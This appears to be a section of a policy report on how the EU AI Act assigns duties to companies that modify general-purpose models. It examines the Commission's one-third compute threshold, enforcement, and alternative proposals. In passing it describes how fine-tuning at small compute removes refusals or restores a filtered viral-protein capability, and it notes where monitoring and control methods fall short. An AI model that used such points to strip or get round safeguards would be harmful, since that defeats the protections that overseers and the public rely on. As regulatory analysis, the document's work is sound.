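A company that builds a model into a product may instead be the provider of an AI system, and its duties depend on what the system is for. The strictest duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a high-risk purpose. None of these rules depends on compute, so Article 25 could apply to a company that has only added tools.

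The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 also gives developers a reason to state limits on use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

In July 2026 a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for safety components in products. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

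### The one-third rule

The Act does not define when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. A passage in its preamble, which negotiators added after the political agreement, limits a modifier's duties to the modification. Bertuzzi (2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, took the passage to mean that anyone who altered a model would have duties in proportion to the change. Throughout the negotiations, however, European companies had heard that the rules would cover only developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

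The Commission adopted a much narrower reading in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for this is

M > C / 3,

where C is the computation that went into training the original model and M is the computation that went into modifying it. A modifier who doesn't know C should estimate it, and one who cannot reasonably do so uses a substitute threshold. The costs below are for computing alone, at the processor prices assumed in the protein experiments.

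| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold for the modification | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its training compute, C | C / 3 | Depends on the model |
| Only that it is an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² operations | $110,000 |
| Only that it has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | $11 million |

The substitute thresholds are a third of the minimum for each class, so a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute rarely gets a higher limit than one who does. If a model took 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier who knows this may use up to 3.3 × 10²³, ten times the substitute. The table also shows that a modifier of any model above the 10²⁵ mark could spend roughly $11 million on computing before crossing the threshold, which is more than the seven-figure budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined.

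A draft from April 2025 had used fixed amounts, 3 × 10²¹ operations for ordinary models and 3 × 10²⁴ for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with P parameters takes about 6PD operations to train on D tokens. If a modifier retrains the whole model on d new tokens, then

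M / C ≈ 6Pd / 6PD = d / D.

Model size cancels out, so in this simple case a modifier becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within about 30% of the true figure. If a modifier overestimates the original model's training compute by 30%, a modification that actually used 40% of it appears to have used only 31%.

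A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the safety duties.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also left some doubt about how strict the rule is. In the guidelines, it uses the one-third figure as an indication of a significant change, which leaves room to treat a smaller but dangerous modification as significant. In the FAQ, it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one-third. A company planning a modification would reasonably rely on the FAQ.

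Mayer Brown's summary of the changes through July 2026 mentions no amendment to the one-third rule. The Commission has said it may revise its approach as the market develops, and it expects more modifiers to cross the threshold as they use more compute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could ruin a small firm. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

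Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a hosted model would end access to it, but a recall could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to an official document described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, weights and servers.

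These powers are unlikely to affect a modifier who stays below the one-third threshold. The Act's rules on models therefore add almost nothing to P, the expected penalty in the earlier comparison, though such a modifier may still face a lawsuit or the rules on high-risk systems. Hobbyists may fall outside the rules even if they cross the threshold, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

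### An illustration from protein models

An effective modification can fall far below the threshold, as it did when Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered skill to a protein model. The example is only illustrative, because the model may not count as general-purpose. It doesn't generate human language, and its training took far fewer than 10²³ operations. The guidelines exclude, for example, a model that only predicts the weather, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

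The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.

A third of this is 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Restoring the model's ability to fill in viral proteins took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 80 to 135 times less. The threshold would be 105 billion tokens of data, and the recovery needed about 1 billion.

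By the same calculation, recovery took 0.10–0.16% of the original computation at 150 million parameters, about 0.35% at 650 million and 0.25–0.42% at 3 billion. Larger models might need a larger share, but this trend gives little reason to expect that share to approach one-third.

Tooling and ensembling may not count, because the Act's compute thresholds measure only training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered only once. With repeated sampling or longer reasoning, 10²⁴ might be enough, which is below the threshold for systemic risk.

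The rule can also apply to harmless work. A publisher that trained a small general-purpose model on Finnish literature, using 40% as much compute as its original training, would become a provider and have to document what it did, but a company that used 0.1% to remove the same model's refusals would not become one.

### The case for a high threshold

The Commission defends the rule as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses so little computation that most developers who modify models can ignore the threshold.

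There are also many modifiers. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Compliance tends to cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. If start-ups left the market because of these costs, the rules would strengthen the large developers.

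A regulator could not supervise so many companies closely. Bertuzzi thought the AI Office would probably concentrate on the leading providers and investigate modifiers only after something had gone wrong. An official who reviewed one model per working day would need about 50 years to get through just the 12,000 or so repositories of uncensored models that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face.

These are good reasons not to impose the full set of duties on every company that modifies a model, but they are weaker reasons for exempting nearly all of them from every duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the duties of model providers manageable, and a company that modifies an ordinary model has to document only its own changes. A short form describing those changes would cost little. Safety testing for a model with systemic risk is far more expensive, so the Commission's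 concern about small firms has more force there.

### The gap below the threshold

When a modification stays below the one-third threshold, it is unclear who has to update the model's documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, concludes that the duty seems to stay with the original provider, which did not make the change and may not know about it. The Act doesn't require modifiers to inform the provider. A fine-tuned model with new biases and risks could therefore be in use with documentation that describes only the original model.

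The European Commission holds companies responsible for large changes they make to systemic-risk models, partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to close the gap. A provider could require customers to report modifications, allow audits, supply the missing documentation and pay any fines their changes cause. It could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning they do. This might work when two companies negotiate a licence, but not when thousands of anonymous people download a file. An open-weight developer that sets strict terms could also lose its exemption, since the Commission allows only proportionate, safety-related restrictions in an open-source licence.

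Orrick mentions a possible exception, because under general EU product rules a company that sells a modified model under its own name or trademark may become responsible for it. If the Commission applied this to every model uploaded under a new name, a large share of the companies that modify models commercially would become providers, which would contradict the FAQ.

It is also unsettled whether modifications add up over time. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case several small changes together create a new model. The problem is harder when different companies make the changes. Suppose three companies successively modify a model, each using 30% of the original model's training compute. Together they have added 90%, but none of them has crossed the threshold by itself.

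### Duties on modifiers, duties on developers, or guidance

In a paper about EU and UK policy, Williams and colleagues compare three ways to address the risks from modified models. The most direct is to put duties on the people who modify them. A regulator could then act against someone who makes a model more dangerous, and honest companies would know what they had to check. Even a simple registration duty would let regulators know who is modifying which models. But the regime would become much larger, and some modifiers could not comply. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model may not notice that it has weakened a safeguard, and it may lack the access needed to fix the problem.

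The duties could instead go to the original developer. It might have to check who its customers are, monitor how they modify its model, limit what they can change, and leave a safety margin for improvements it did not foresee. Several developers say they already do some of this. But a developer might find it easiest to ban all modification, or to record everything its customers do. It could also avoid a ban on training with certain data by having a separate subsidiary do the training. Most of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

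Governments could also leave the law as it is and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits. Guidance is quick to introduce and can serve as a trial for later rules, but the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to follow it. Lawsuits can deal with harms that no legislator predicted, but only after they happen, and the victim has to prove that the modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, and suggest that one reason is how hard this is to prove.

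They recommend starting with guidance and with duties on developers, while watching for evidence that modifiers need duties of their own. If they do, the regulator could ask the following questions:

- Do the rules already cover the original model?
- If so, did the modifier knowingly weaken its safeguards in a significant way?
- If not, did the modifier have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer?

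The rules would apply to the modifier if the answer was yes to the first question and to either of the others. The modifier would then have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken steps to control it.

This test suits the cases in this report much better than the one-third rule. It would cover a company that publishes an uncensored copy of a regulated model, however little compute that took, but not the publisher of Finnish literature. Compute would be only one possible sign of risk.

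It has weaknesses too. Someone who greatly improves a model too small for the rules would be exempt at the first question, even though Williams and colleagues accept that such a model could become dangerous. The last question depends on what a modifier had reason to believe, which can be disputed. Anonymous uploaders would also be no easier to find under a clear rule.

### A test based on consequences

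In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold but combining it with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a change adds or increases a risk. They borrow from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use for factories and products. The company lists the ways its system could fail, then considers how severe each failure would be, how often it might happen and how easy it would be to detect.

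Their examples show why compute alone is a poor guide. In one, a maintenance assistant looks up outdated manuals and gives workers dangerous instructions, even though nobody has trained the model further and M is zero. In another, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports that include accusations against people at an institution, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor who works there. A small amount of such data could be enough to cause this.

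Hacker and Holweg argue that the original provider and the modifier both shape what a modified model does, so both should test it. The provider would test the original on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test the new version in its intended setting. If something goes wrong, they can run the same test on a stored copy of the original. If the original behaves properly, the fault probably lies in the modification. This comparison is easy with open weights, because anyone can keep the original, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider keeping old versions available.

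Hacker and Holweg also propose a public database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms, which would still be liable for damage. They argue that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer and may have to pay for harm from defects. They want the directive and the AI Act to define a substantial modification the same way, so that whoever becomes the new provider also becomes the manufacturer.

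A shared definition would spare companies from applying two tests, but a flaw in it would affect both laws. If both used the one-third rule alone, a company could cause serious harm with a modification that used little compute and not count as either a provider or a manufacturer. Consequence scanning would prevent this, provided that companies assess their own work honestly. However, a company that expects new duties if it finds a serious risk has a reason not to look for one carefully.

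### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues group California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the EU's rules as efforts that focus on how developers build and release the most advanced models. Neither state law mainly targets companies that modify someone else's model.

Goemans and colleagues think governments will need to supplement such rules, because so much capability is now added after training. They suggest regulating some of the systems that companies build around models. If a firm's coding assistant is far more capable than the underlying model, the firm is better placed than the model's developer to test the assistant. Most products add little to the model's capabilities, though, so a regulator would have to identify the few that add a lot.

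Another approach is to regulate the whole organisation, including its internal reporting and how it decides on risk. Regulators could require a company to review a model again whenever it lets the model reason for much longer or adopts a new harness, changes that a training threshold would miss. The approach works poorly for open-weight models, where no single organisation is responsible for the result, and it can turn into paperwork.

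The proposals for AI agents include limits on what an agent may access, a unique identifier for each agent, and common rules for how agents communicate. Identifiers could help a financial regulator see that thousands of trading agents share a model, which it could not learn by testing a single agent.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are and look for signs of misuse. They might examine a customer's records only if a classifier flags dangerous content and the customer's computing use rises sharply. Privacy law and confidentiality contracts make this difficult, and small projects would not stand out. Restoring the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, about as much as an ordinary student project might use.

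Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But these methods are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None was adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Controls on the platform that runs a model can survive fine-tuning, which can remove controls inside the model.

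Some protections don't depend on the model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. A supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it with a filtered model, a restored one or no AI.
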